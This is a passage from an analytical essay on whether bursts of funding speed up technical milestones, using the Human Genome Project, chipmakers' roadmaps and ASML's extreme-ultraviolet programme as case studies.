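A sensible planner with no rival and no interest in saving money may also spend nothing for a long time and then spend everything at once. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues argued this in a half-joking 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a scientist with a fixed budget for one computer and a very long calculation to run waits before buying, the calculation starts later but runs faster.

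Suppose that the calculation would take N months on a computer bought today. If the scientist waits s months, the result arrives after

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

Each extra month of waiting delays the start by a month and cuts the running time by about 3.8%. That cut is more than a month only if the calculation would still take longer than about 26 months. The scientist should therefore start at once if the calculation would take less than about 26 months, and otherwise wait until it would take 26.

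For a calculation that would take 60 months today, the results are:

| Months spent waiting | Months spent computing | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 | 38 | 50 |
| 22 | 26 | 48 |
| 36 | 15 | 51 |
| 52 | 8 | 60 |

If computers double in speed every 18 months, the fastest way to finish a calculation that would take five years on today's machines is to wait about 22 months and then compute for 26, which saves a year. Someone who waits a little over four years still finishes as early as someone who starts today. A calculation twice as long needs only 18 more months of waiting, because computers double in speed again in that time.

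Scientists do face this choice. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on studying stars through their vibrations, repeats the 26-month rule in its discussion of future computers. Its author had built a specialised parallel computer, and within about three years 16 newer processors could match it at a lower price.

The scientist plans from the start to spend nothing for 22 months and then the whole budget at once, with the result about two years away. To an outsider this would look like a surge, though the scientist has not become more excited. Cheaper computers also make the goal look closer, so optimism and spending may rise together even if optimism has no effect on the budget.

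The surge is more sudden when tools improve faster. At the growth rates given earlier for AI, hardware and algorithms together improve almost fourfold a year. For a training run that would take 60 months today on a fixed budget, the best plan under the same formula would be to wait 17 months and then compute for 9.

Waiting helps only if computing power keeps growing fast enough. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the argument for waiting but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If computing power began to double only every 36 months just after the scientist decided to wait 22 months, the result would arrive after 61 months, slightly later than if the scientist had started at once. The argument also depends on computers improving whether or not people buy them. If every customer waited, chip companies would have less money to develop better ones. A scientist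 who could afford a second computer later and divide the work between the two would do better to start now.

A rival discourages this kind of waiting less than it discourages the firm's delay in the single-firm model. The firm delays spending because money paid later costs less, and in a race it could lose the prize by doing so. The scientist waits because waiting gives the earliest result, so a competitor with the same budget who started at once would finish a year later. Uncertainty about the length of the calculation weakens this advantage, because a rival who started today could win if it turned out to need only 20 months.

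### What a late surge reveals

Discounting, a competitor that has just caught up, and falling prices can each cause a late surge in investment, whether or not the goal seems any closer, so the surge alone doesn't show why the money was spent. The events around it are better evidence. A firm that raises its budget when a rival succeeds and cuts it when the rival quits is probably racing. If many groups, including some with no competitors, start buying when a tool becomes cheap enough, they were probably waiting for the price to fall.

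In Grossman and Shapiro's model of a race, both firms already know how hard each stage is, so a rival's breakthrough changes only who is ahead. In practice, a breakthrough may also show that something people doubted is possible. If a firm doubles its budget after a rival's success, its motive could be fear of losing, new confidence that the goal is near, or both.

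## Genome sequencing

The Human Genome Project is a good test of both premises. Its planners set out in 1990 to read all of human DNA by 2005. In 1998 a private company, soon named Celera, announced that it would get there first. Spending rose, the project's leaders brought their deadlines forward, and in April 2003 they declared the work complete, two years early. But cheaper sequencing did more than bigger budgets to speed up the project, which may have been on course for 2003 before Celera existed.

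DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit called bases. The human genome, one full set of a person's DNA, has about 3 billion of them, and sequencing it means working out their order. A machine in the 1990s could read only a few hundred bases at a time, so laboratories copied the DNA, broke the copies into short overlapping fragments, read the fragments and used software to piece them together. Machines can do most of this, and the result is a draft with gaps and mistakes. In the next stage, called finishing, skilled staff close the gaps and correct the mistakes until no more than one base in 10,000 is wrong. Finishing makes up at least half the cost, according to *The Common Thread* (Sulston, 2002), a frank but partisan account of the project by John Sulston, who ran the Sanger Centre, Britain's main sequencing laboratory.

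### The American budget

*The Human Genome Project* (Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, 2003) traces the plan to 1988, when a committee of the US National Research Council called for a 15-year project costing about $200 million a year. The Department of Energy and the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), paid the American share. The table adds the genome-project line in NHGRI's accounts to the Energy Department's spending. The last column gives NHGRI's grants to research centres, which by the late 1990s paid mainly for large sequencing laboratories.

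| Fiscal year | Federal genome funding ($m) | Change on the year before | NHGRI grants to research centres ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 87 | – | 8 |
| 1991 | 135 | +55% | 21 |
| 1992 | 164 | +22% | 30 |
| 1993 | 169 | +3% | 32 |
| 1994 | 171 | +1% | 33 |
| 1995 | 183 | +7% | 38 |
| 1996 | 201 | +10% | 43 |
| 1997 | 223 | +11% | 53 |
| 1998 | 257 | +15% | 71 |
| 1999 | 317 | +23% | 139 |
| 2000 | 360 | +14% | 167 |
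| 2001 | 395 | +10% | 195 |
| 2002 | 435 | +10% | 215 |
| 2003 | 437 | 0% | 215 |

The largest percentage rise in funding came in 1991, when the milestone was 14 years off, because the programme was new and small. Growth almost stopped in 1993 and 1994, then picked up every year until 1999. Fiscal year 1999 began in October 1998, five months after Celera's launch, so it was the first year in which Congress could have responded to it.

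Federal genome funding rose 23% in 1999, measured the same way in both years. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* page shows a rise of only 4% because it counts everything NHGRI spent up to 1998, including research in its own laboratories, but from 1999 it counts only the genome-project line. The 4% figure is therefore not good evidence that Celera had little effect on federal funding.

Part of that increase came from Congress doubling the budget of the whole NIH, from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.2 billion in 2003, according to *GOP Delivers on Promise*, a Republican chart of the agency's funding. The genome also had a short surge of its own. NHGRI's genome line grew 32% in 1999 and 20% in 2000, while NIH as a whole grew 15% and 14%. The two grew at the same rate in 2001, and the genome line grew more slowly after that. If it had only kept pace with NIH, it would have had about $74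 million less over 1999 and 2000, or 15% of what it spent in those years.

The mix of NHGRI's spending changed much more than the total. In 1999 the institute nearly doubled its grants to research centres, from $71 million to $139 million, and cut its grants for individual research projects from $84 million to $66 million. After years of funding maps, new techniques and smaller genomes, it was now paying for large-scale sequencing.

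Spending also did not fall after the project ended. NHGRI's genome line was $373 million in 2003 and $383 million in 2004. Grossman and Shapiro's firm stops paying when it wins the prize, but Congress was funding a field of research that continued after the project. According to the Energy Department's page, human sequencing took only a small fraction of the $3 billion often given as the project's cost. The rest went to other organisms, studies of disease, new technology, computing and ethics.

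### An early plan that funders would not fully pay for

In late 1994 Sulston and Robert Waterston, who ran the sequencing centre at Washington University in St. Louis, told funders that the goal could be reached well before 2005. Waterston had worked out that each of their laboratories could raise its output from about 10 million bases a year to 200 million for roughly $20 million a year, or 10 cents a base. With a third group, they could produce a good draft of the whole genome in five years from 1996 and finish it later. Sulston recalls that when Waterston presented the plan to the other laboratory heads, they did not seriously dispute the arithmetic but worried that the supply of mapped DNA would run short, and that nobody would bother to finish the genome once a draft existed.

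The Sanger Centre asked for £147 million over seven years to sequence a third of the genome. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, gave about £60 million to sequence a sixth. The Medical Research Council, which had been expected to match Wellcome, gave £10 million over five years, and part of that was for sequencing a worm. In the United States, Waterston got a quarter of the first-year money requested, because reviewers thought a better method might appear within three years. NIH chose to start with pilot projects at six centres. BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) puts the pilots' budget at $60 million over three years and reports that the target date for the full sequence was still 2005.

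This episode is only weak evidence against the spending premise, because not all the funders shared Sulston's view of how close the goal was. Eric Lander, who ran the genome centre at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, thought the plan premature because the laboratories had not automated enough. The Medical Research Council had already committed most of its budget. Mike Dexter, who chaired the British review and later became Wellcome's director, defended the decision with the general argument for waiting, saying that money spent in 1995 would have gone partly on old machines and expensive chemicals.

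Sulston replies that sequencing became cheaper because the existing method grew more efficient as the big laboratories used it, not because a miracle technology arrived. Over five years the cost fell from about 75 cents a base to below 15. If so, a funder who waits saves money only because others keep sequencing.

### Celera's arrival

News of the rival broke on 8 May 1998. Craig Venter, a biologist who had sequenced several bacteria, had at least $300 million from Perkin-Elmer, whose subsidiary made the sequencing machines most laboratories used. That was more than the American government spent on the whole genome project that year. Venter planned to install 230 machines of a new type, produce a "substantially complete" genome by 2001 and sell access to the data. The public laboratories first mapped large pieces of DNA and then sequenced each piece. Venter planned to skip the map, break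 up the whole genome at once and rely on computers to reassemble it.

Five days later Wellcome doubled its funding for the Sanger Centre so that the centre could take on a third of the genome. Sulston's team had spent months preparing the bid and had long since fixed the date of its meeting with Wellcome's governors. yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* calls the timing a coincidence, though in Wellcome's *The Human Genome Project* a former Sanger scientist remembers the increase as a response to Celera. Sulston added a line about Venter's company to a slide and told the governors that the genome might fall into private hands without a strong British effort. Celera probably made the governors readier to agree, but it did not prompt the request or set its size.

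Celera's announcement could instead have reduced public funding. Michael Morgan, the Wellcome official who had worked on the bid, at first feared that the governors would see no reason to pay for something a company was about to do. American scientists had the same fear about Congress, which held a hearing in June. Unlike a firm racing for a prize, a public funder that only wanted the sequence to exist could have left the work to Celera and saved its money. The public funders kept going because they wanted the sequence to be free to everyone, and Celera planned to charge. Celera's entry made finishing first more valuable to them but gave them little information about how soon the sequence could be finished.

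Perkin-Elmer also had mixed motives. If Celera won, the company would control the data, and if the public laboratories fought back, they would have to buy its machines at about $300,000 each. The Whitehead Institute ordered 125 of them and the Sanger Centre 30. Sulston recounts that Tony White, the chief executive, later said launching Celera had "set off an arms race". The machine business sold more than $1 billion of equipment and supplies in the following year. The $300 million investment was therefore weak evidence of how close the genome was, because it could pay off even if Celera lost.

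### How the dates moved

| Plan | Draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 1990 | none | 2005 |
| Sulston and Waterston, 1994–95 | 2001 | 2002 |
| Five-year plan, September 1998 | end of 2001 | end of 2003 |
| Revised plan, March 1999 | spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

The public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 four months after Celera's launch, and many people in private companies saw this as a reaction to Celera. In Goodman's 1998 report, *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003*, NHGRI's director, Francis Collins, concedes that the private plans had a "crystallizing effect" but insists that the public project would have kept the new date even if Celera had given up the next day. Richard Gibbs, who ran the centre at Baylor College of Medicine, pointed out that the project had described itself as two years ahead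 of schedule since 1995.

Both had a reason to deny that a competitor had forced them to act, but the record from before 1998 supports their denial. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the agencies rewrote their first five-year plan in 1993 because progress had been unexpectedly fast. NIH's chronology shows that researchers completed the genetic map, an early goal, in 1994, a year ahead of schedule. The estimated time saved by the surge is two years if the baseline is the 1990 plan, but it might be zero if the baseline is the project's position in 1995.

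The draft genome is better evidence that money and urgency can bring a milestone forward. In September 1998 the public project's leaders promised a draft by the end of 2001. At a meeting in Houston in February 1999, they decided to produce it by spring 2000, and large sums followed at once. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* lists $81.6 million for three American centres, which Sulston describes as ten months' funding. Wellcome released £48 million to the Sanger Centre over 12 months, according to CORDIS's *Human Genome Project accelerates towards goal*. That was more than five times the average yearly rate of its 1995 grant, though some of it may have been money Wellcome had already promised for later years. The public project and Celera announced their drafts together on 26 June 2000, a year and a half before the date promised in 1998.

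How much of that year and a half to credit to Celera is a matter of judgement. Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule* reports that the leaders credited the efficiency of the pilot projects, while Sulston admitted that the private effort had "raised the temperature". According to the memoir, Sulston supported the faster draft partly to put the sequence beyond the reach of patents before Celera could claim them, and Collins told the other laboratories that Congress was under pressure to close the public project. Without a rival, the laboratories would probably have kept closer to their September plan, under which they sequenced and finished more nearly in step. It therefore seems fair to credit the race with a year or more of the gain on the draft.

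The finished sequence gained much less, arriving in April 2003, about eight months before the deadline set in September 1998. Waterston had said at Houston that the old approach could finish half the genome by the end of 2000, and had warned that rushing the draft would interfere with that work. The leaders had given up some progress on the finished sequence to get the draft sooner.

Funders had refused to pay in full for the plan that Sulston and Waterston proposed. The draft came about a year sooner than the two had proposed, though it was less accurate than they had intended. The finished sequence came perhaps a year later than their target. These dates suggest that the funders' caution in 1995 did the project little harm, although a competitor's arrival had sped it up in the meantime.

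### Money, machines and preparation

The 1998 plan also set targets for capacity and cost. By 2003, the laboratories were to finish 500 million bases a year at no more than 25 cents per base. Collins and colleagues report that by November 2002 the laboratories could finish about 1,400 million a year at about 9 cents per base.

These figures give a rough idea of what money contributed. In October 1998 the world's laboratories could finish about 90 million bases a year at about 50 cents each, which implies spending of $45 million a year. The figures for 2002 imply $126 million. Spending on finished sequence at full capacity had therefore risen 2.8-fold, while the cost of a base had fallen 5.6-fold. Each change can be tried without the other, to see how long 3 billion bases would have taken:

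| | Spending $45m a year | Spending $126m a year |
|---|---|---|
| At 50 cents a base | 33 years | 12 years |
| At 9 cents a base | 6 years | 2 years |

The laboratories would have needed 12 years with the bigger budget and the old costs. With the old budget and the new, lower costs, they would have needed six, and would have met the 1998 capacity target exactly. Falling costs had about twice the effect of extra spending.

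Money helped bring down the cost of sequencing, but much of that money came early. By March 1999, when NHGRI and Wellcome announced their large awards, the pilot projects had already cut the average cost to between 20 and 30 cents per base. They and their international partners had also sequenced more than 480 million bases, of which 260 million were finished. The 1999 surge cannot have caused this progress, because it came later.

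Comparing dates cannot fully separate Celera's effect from that of the new sequencing machines, because both came from Perkin-Elmer at the same time. The machines, which read DNA in fine tubes instead of slabs of gel, were faster and needed less labour. They reached the laboratories in 1999, just as budgets rose. They would have come without Celera, because the public laboratories had been asking for an alternative to gels and federal grants had paid for part of the research. But Perkin-Elmer created Celera partly because it wanted to sell the machines.

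Collins and colleagues report that the machines performed poorly for the first few months. The Sanger Centre had to fit out an empty wing, reorganise how it handled samples and cope with computers that crashed repeatedly for nearly a month, and it missed its production targets for much of 1999. In the centres' experience, attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year nearly always failed, and the Houston plan required a tenfold increase in a few months. They still managed it, and by January 2000 the public laboratories were sequencing 1,000 bases a second, or 86 million a day, close to Celera's goal of 100 million.

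The laboratories could grow so quickly because they had prepared for years. Critics complained in 1998 that the project had finished only 3% of the genome halfway through its schedule. Sulston answers that the figure was 13% with unfinished pieces included, and that the laboratories had deliberately spent the first six years practising on smaller genomes and improving their methods. By the Houston meeting they had sequenced less than 15% of the genome, but they had the automation, software and management systems they needed. The problem now had what Levin and Maas call a large surface area, because 20 centres in six countries could each work on a different stretch of DNA at the same time. The same surge of money would have bought very little in the mid-1980s, when the best-equipped laboratories read about 1,000 bases a day and one of them would have needed some 8,000 years to read the whole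 genome.

The preparation was partly organisational. Northwestern University's *Digital archive reveals how NIH built the field of genomics* (2026) describes a study of project archives, which found that NIH's leaders coordinated the laboratories and helped to solve technical problems that no single laboratory could manage. For example, several centres had money and machines in 1999 but not enough mapped pieces of DNA to sequence, until Waterston's laboratory took over the supply for the American centres and built a central map.

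### What "complete" left out

The sequence of April 2003 covered about 92% of the human genome. Collins and colleagues report that it covered about 98% of the part that contains genes, against a goal of 95%. Most of the missing DNA consists of long repeats, where a fragment fits equally well in many places. The planners had expected this. Goodman explains that the 1998 plan defined a complete sequence as the part of human DNA that laboratories could copy and read with the technology of the time. The project published chromosome 22 as its first finished human chromosome in December 1999, although the sequence left out one whole arm and had 11 gaps in the other.

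Researchers did not publish the remaining 8% until 2022, after they had machines that could read much longer stretches of DNA. More money in 1999 would hardly have helped, because nobody then had a way to put the repeats in order. The project was two years early in completing the sequence its planners had defined, but a different group did not complete every base until 17 years after the planned date. The surge could bring the first milestone forward because the method for it already existed.

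The same loose definition of a complete genome makes it hard to say who won the race. Celera promised a "substantially complete" genome four years before the public project's target date, but it meant a draft, while the public project was aiming for a finished sequence. Critics also argued that Celera could not have met its date without the public project's data, which anyone could download.

### The fall in cost after 2003

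Sequencing became far cheaper after the project ended. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, describe the graph of that fall as an icon of the field. Wellcome puts the cost of sequencing a human genome at $95 million in 2001, $342,500 in 2008 and $525 in 2022. The cost fell about 280-fold from 2001 to 2008, compared with about 25-fold at the pace of Moore's law.

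The American grants for cheaper sequencing came before the steepest fall in its cost. According to Anderson's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*, NIH invited proposals in February 2004 for technology that would cut the cost of sequencing a genome to $1,000. Sequencing a mammal-sized genome then cost between $10 million and $50 million, and the agency hoped to cut that 10,000-fold in ten years. The cost was still about $10 million when NHGRI later expanded the programme, according to analytica-world's *NHGRI Expands Effort to Revolutionize Sequencing Technologies*. By 2008 it had fallen to a thirtieth of that.

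Private investment also came early. The first two firms to sell the new generation of sequencing machines were 454 Life Sciences, founded in 2000, and Solexa, founded in 1998. 454's machine went on sale in 2005 and Solexa's in 2006. Roche bought 454 and Illumina bought Solexa in 2007, after the technology had been shown to work but before most of the fall in sequencing costs. Investors therefore funded the invention before anyone could see the drop in cost, and larger companies funded its expansion once they could.

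This order of events fits the speed premise, but it would look the same if the technology had been about to arrive anyway. Jeff Schloss, who ran NHGRI's programme, justified the grants in 2004 by saying that "the science is ready". On that account, the institute paid for cheap sequencing because it already looked close, which supports the spending premise but weakens the grants as evidence for the speed premise. Total federal spending did not surge in these years. NHGRI's genome line stayed between $383 million and $389 million from 2004 to 2007, and the institute budgeted about the same for 2008. If public money did hasten the fall in cost, it was through a few well-aimed grants within a flat budget.

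## Semiconductors

Most milestones arrive only once, which makes it hard to tell how much sooner they came because of money. Chip companies reach a similar milestone every few years, when they learn to print smaller circuits on silicon, and for about twenty years they published the dates they expected to reach it. Their record gives only limited support to the idea that a surge of money brings a goal sooner. They have raised research spending enormously since the early 1970s, mostly to keep to a steady schedule while the work got harder. They sped up in the 1990s, but competition and better planning may explain that just as well as money does. In 2012 three of them paid a supplier to develop extreme-ultraviolet printing and larger silicon wafers faster. The printing came into use about five years later than the supplier had forecast, and work on the wafers stopped.

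### A schedule that companies spent to meet

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year until 1975. His argument did not depend on making components smaller, because companies could have made bigger chips instead (Flamm 2004, *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*), and in fact they did both. In 1975 Moore calculated that the number of components had risen about 65,000-fold since 1960. He attributed a factor of 32 to denser components, 20 to larger chips and about 100 to clever design. Moore thought that designers had nearly run out of clever ideas, and changed his prediction to a doubling every two years. Since then people have quoted "Moore's law" as a doubling every 18 months or every two years.

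Chipmakers advance in steps called technology nodes. Each node is a new generation of printing equipment and the materials it needs, and it usually makes the smallest feature on a chip about 30% narrower. A component that shrinks by 30% in both directions takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon. If processing that silicon costs the same, each component costs half as much. A new node every three years then cuts the cost per component by about 21% a year, and one every two years cuts it by about 29%.

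Flamm suggests that Moore's law worked as a self-reinforcing expectation up to the end of the 1980s. Each company expected its competitors to bring out the next generation on schedule, so it spent whatever it needed to do the same. No law of physics set the schedule, and it was probably not the most profitable one for any company, since each could have moved more slowly if its rivals had.

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, the next generation of chips was always about three years away, so it looked no closer in 1990 than in 1980. Companies spent more because each generation was harder to develop than the last and they still had about three years to do it, rather than because it looked closer. Firms in Grossman and Shapiro's model of a race also spend more when their rivals do, but chip companies could respond to rivals' progress before it happened, because everyone knew roughly when to expect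 it.

### From three years to two

In the 1980s American chip companies were falling behind Japanese ones. In 1987 the American companies began planning SEMATECH, a research consortium with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. *International Technology Roadmaps*, written by two people who worked at SEMATECH, describes how its plans developed (Spencer and Seidel, 2004). In April 1991 nearly 100 specialists from industry, government and universities met to consider whether American companies could get about one generation ahead of the existing forecasts by 2000. Most of the industry came to believe this was possible but doubted it was worth the cost.

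In 1992 SEMATECH adopted a new plan to shorten the time between chip generations. That year about 200 specialists drew up the first national roadmap, a 15-year timetable of feature sizes and the equipment and materials each would need. Such a timetable helps because a new printing machine is of little use until the chemicals, inspection tools and factories it needs are ready. The planners could also identify the problems most likely to hold up a whole generation and direct research to them.

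Companies then moved faster than the roadmap. The table compares three generations with the accelerated plan of 1991 and with the second roadmap, from 1994:

| Smallest feature | Accelerated plan, 1991 | Roadmap, 1994 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometres | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nanometres | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nanometres | 2000 | 2004 | 2001 |

By 2001 the industry was three years ahead of its 1994 roadmap and only about a year behind the 1991 plan, whose cost it had questioned at the time. The dates are only roughly comparable, because the two plans concerned different kinds of memory chip and the last step in the 1991 plan was 120 nanometres.

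SEMATECH set out to shorten the interval between chip generations, and it shortened within about five years. In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), Flamm attributes the change to the consortium's roadmaps and concludes that coordination apparently raised the pace of innovation for more than a decade. This is plausible because dozens of suppliers had to deliver their parts of each generation at the same time. Announcing a date may also have helped. Flamm suggested in 2004 that when a large group of buyers committed to specific targets, suppliers had good reason to expect a shorter schedule, and so they made it happen.

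However, the roadmaps came too late to explain how the acceleration began. The 1992 and 1994 roadmaps both kept the three-year interval. Many experts in 1994 doubted that the industry could maintain even that pace, and Spencer and Seidel write that the planners kept it because they could not agree on how to model a slowdown. The 250-nanometre generation then arrived a year early, and planners did not adopt a two-year interval until the 1997 roadmap, for the next generation. In 1999 they planned a return to a longer interval, but companies ignored the plan.

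Competition had also become fiercer. Korean companies were by then major producers and Taiwanese companies were growing quickly, so American firms had good reason to hurry with or without a roadmap. Intel had a further reason, because it had fallen behind in manufacturing after leaving the memory-chip business in 1985. By 1991 it was adopting new generations of manufacturing technology three years after the memory makers. It then moved to a new generation every two years while the rest of the industry still took three, and caught up in 1997.

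Even the date when the industry moved to a two-year cycle is uncertain. Its roadmaps first put the move in 1995, but those published after 2004 put it in 1998. Prices are inconclusive too. The price of comparable memory chips and processors fell by more than 60% a year in the late 1990s, but Flamm calculated that the faster arrival of new generations and continued clever design could explain a fall of only about 41% a year. The rest probably came from temporary causes such as weak demand and intense competition.

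The roadmaps probably helped companies keep up a two-year pace, but there is only weak evidence that they started it. Public money is even less likely to have caused the acceleration, because the federal government stopped funding SEMATECH in fiscal year 1996, around the time the pace picked up. The faster pace did require more private money, since a company that moves to a new generation every two years instead of every three pays for 50% more generations in a decade. But on this account companies chose the faster schedule and then paid for it, so the rise in spending does not show that they had found the next generation to be closer than expected.

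The two-year cycle ended in 2014. Intel then expected its next generation no earlier than late 2018, a gap of about four years. Intel and others had reportedly left the roadmap process around 2012. The slowdown may be further evidence that coordination caused the acceleration, but the companies may equally have left because the work had become too hard to fit a common timetable.

### Eighteen times the research

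Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Over that period the number of transistors, or electronic switches, on a processor chip doubled about every two years. Because the rate of progress stayed about the same while effort rose 18-fold, they conclude that research productivity, the rate of progress divided by the effort, fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year.

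Research effort is measured here by adding up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers around the world, then dividing each year's total by the average income that year of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired. Dividing by wages matters because skilled people become more expensive as an economy grows, and a budget that only keeps up with their pay does not buy any more research. The measure also makes some allowance for talent, because if companies run out of excellent researchers and hire less able ones at lower pay, spending rises by less than the number of people.

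The main difficulty is deciding which research to count. Companies such as Samsung and IBM also work on many other things, so Bloom and colleagues used the share of each company's patents that concerned semiconductors to estimate how much of its research budget to include. Research effort rose 8-fold on their narrowest count for the whole industry and 26-fold on their broadest. Intel's rose 347-fold, but mostly because the company grew, having done only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The industry estimates would be too high if the early data left out companies that have since disappeared. To try to avoid this, they included once-important firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

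An 18-fold rise over 43 years means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If this was a fixed property of the technology, a simple calculation shows what other budgets would have achieved:

| Research effort, 1971–2014 | Doublings by 2014 |
|---|---|
| Stays at the 1971 level | about 10 |
| Rises 18-fold, as it did | about 21 |
| Twice the actual level every year | about 26 |

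If the budget had stayed flat instead of growing 18-fold, the industry would have achieved about half as many doublings, and by 2014 each new one would have taken almost eight years. The extra money kept the pace steady but did not quicken it, because the rising difficulty of each doubling offset the whole increase.

A surge beyond the usual increase brings a milestone sooner, but the gain in speed fades. If the industry had suddenly doubled its effort and kept it at twice the planned level, transistor counts would at first have doubled every year instead of every two. After ten years they would have been doubling about every 18 months, and eventually every two years again, with the industry about ten years ahead of its old schedule. A milestone ten years away at the start of the surge would have arrived in about six.

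That calculation assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Bloom and colleagues note that researchers may duplicate one another's work, especially if a company tries to double its effort within a year. If doubling the effort sped up progress by only about 70%, the same milestone would take about six and a half years. It would take even longer if companies could not find the extra people or equipment.

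These figures also cannot show how much of the 1990s acceleration came from money. Bloom and colleagues treat the pace as constant from 1971 to 2014. Transistor counts can rise steadily even when the interval between generations changes, because designers also alter the size and layout of chips. And if companies fixed the date first and then spent what they needed to meet it, the data measure the cost of keeping to a schedule, not how a change in budget would affect the date.

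### Paying ASML to go faster

In 2012 three chip companies paid directly to try to get a new chipmaking technology sooner. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that print circuits by shining light through a patterned plate onto a silicon wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer details. The best machines then in use worked at 193 nanometres, and companies had to expose the same layer more than once to print the finest features. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but almost everything absorbs it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, a laser hits tiny droplets of tin 50,000 times a second.

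The companies also wanted wafers 450 mm across instead of 300 mm. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so a factory can make many more chips at once. Intel (2012) expected the change to cut the cost of a chip by 30–40%, as earlier changes in wafer size had done. Intel hoped its money would bring forward the printing machines for both technologies by up to two years.

Under agreements completed in August 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised ASML €1.38 billion for research over five years (ASML 2012). They also paid €3.85 billion for 23% of ASML's shares, but ASML passed that money on to its other shareholders and spent none of it on research. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2013*, each company promised €276 million for EUV, and Intel promised another €553 million for 450 mm wafers. Together the pledges averaged €276 million a year, nearly half of what ASML spent on research and development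 in 2012. ASML received only €64 million of the pledged money as income in 2013.

The three companies paid because they needed better machines to keep Moore's law going and ASML wanted its largest customers to share the risk, not only because the machines looked close. They were not trying to get ahead of one another, since ASML was free to sell the resulting machines to any chip company.

The dates that ASML expected in 2012 turned out to be far too early:

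| Technology | Expected in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production with the EUV machines then on order | 2013, later 2014 | First commercial product in 2019 |
| Next generation of EUV machines | 2015–2020 | In 2022, ASML expected volume use in 2025 |
| Machines for 450 mm wafers | 2015–2020 | ASML paused work in November 2013 |

ASML paused its work on 450 mm wafers only 16 months after Intel made its promise. According to its annual report, it did so following its customers' decision, and would wait "until customer demand and the timing related to such demand is clear". It moved the staff to other projects and began discussing with Intel how else to use the €553 million. It said it could restart the work if the industry wanted the larger wafers. Flamm found that companies had still not adopted them by 2017 and thought it very uncertain that they ever would.

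Work on EUV continued slowly. In October 2013, *Key decisions on EUV introduction delayed* (2013) reported that chip companies had put off key decisions about it by six to nine months and had prepared a fallback that used the older light. Three months later, ASML (2014) still planned to deliver machines that could print 70 wafers an hour in 2014 and 125 an hour in 2015. The first phones with chips made using EUV went on sale in 2019. In *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history of the project, Jos Benschop, who started the company's EUV programme in 1997, admits that he once predicted volume production in 2006.

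### What the delay shows

EUV reached production in 2019, later than ASML had forecast, but it might have been later still without the money. It would otherwise have arrived in 2021 if the money saved the two years that Intel hoped for, or in 2019 if it saved nothing. Nobody knows which date is right, so the delay alone cannot show whether the money helped.

ASML's forecasts are a poor guide to when EUV would have been ready without the money. The company published them for investors and wanted customers to order the machines. The forecasts were also slipping before any of the money arrived. In its results for the first quarter of 2012, ASML expected chip production with EUV to begin in 2013, but in July, nine days after announcing the programme, it gave the date as 2014.

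It is also unclear how much of the money went into the machines that companies first used in 2019. ASML described the purpose of the programme as EUV technology "beyond the current generation". That description probably best fits a machine with larger optics that can print finer details. In 2022, ASML planned to ship this machine to customers for research by the end of 2023, at least three years later than the period it gave when it launched the programme. But Hofman describes the programme as a contribution to EUV research in general, and advances in the light source or the mirrors could have helped both generations.

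The money seems to have saved less time than Intel hoped. The main obstacle was the light source, which was too weak to print wafers at a speed that chip companies could afford. In 2013, partly to speed up this work, ASML bought Cymer, the supplier developing the source, for about €2.8 billion in shares and cash, more than three times what ASML's customers had promised for EUV over five years. The team still went through many setbacks before the source was powerful enough. This was a single engineering problem with what Levin and Maas would call a small surface area, so a larger budget could not easily spread it across many teams. Another delay came after EUV's launch, when, according to Benschop, chip companies needed a generation or two to learn how to use it fully before they could sell products made with it.

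The 450 mm project is a poor test of whether money speeds up research, because ASML stopped before it could have spent much of Intel's contribution. It does show that pledged money can go unspent. Intel was the only one of the three to set aside money for 450 mm, and its enthusiasm was not enough to keep the project going.

The EUV project gives some support to the idea that investment rises as a milestone gets close. Benschop recalls that customers began to invest heavily in 2018, spending billions on factories and machines because they had come to believe in the technology. But the machines already worked by then, and companies were buying them to make chips to sell, so ordinary commercial demand explains much of this spending. ASML could not meet that demand quickly. In 2022 it was trying to raise production from 40 EUV machines a year to about 60, and its suppliers were struggling to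 keep up. This limit also affects the supply of chips for AI.

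## Goals that looked close and were not

Chip companies backed EUV printing and the 450 mm wafer at the same time. EUV arrived years late, but people now tell its history as a triumph. The 450 mm wafer never reached production, and few people outside the industry remember it. Writers describe a surge of investment as a race if it produces a working product, but most people forget the surges that fail, so the ones that anyone studies are mostly those that worked.

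Studying only successes creates a selection bias that makes money look more effective than it is. Suppose investors rush into 20 goals that look close, but only five are. A historian who studies those five will find that success followed the money every time, although it did so for only a quarter of all 20.

Whether an investment surge counts as a failure can depend on when it is judged. At the end of 2022, self-driving cars looked like an expensive mistake. By September 2026, the public could hail a driverless taxi in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

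### Self-driving cars

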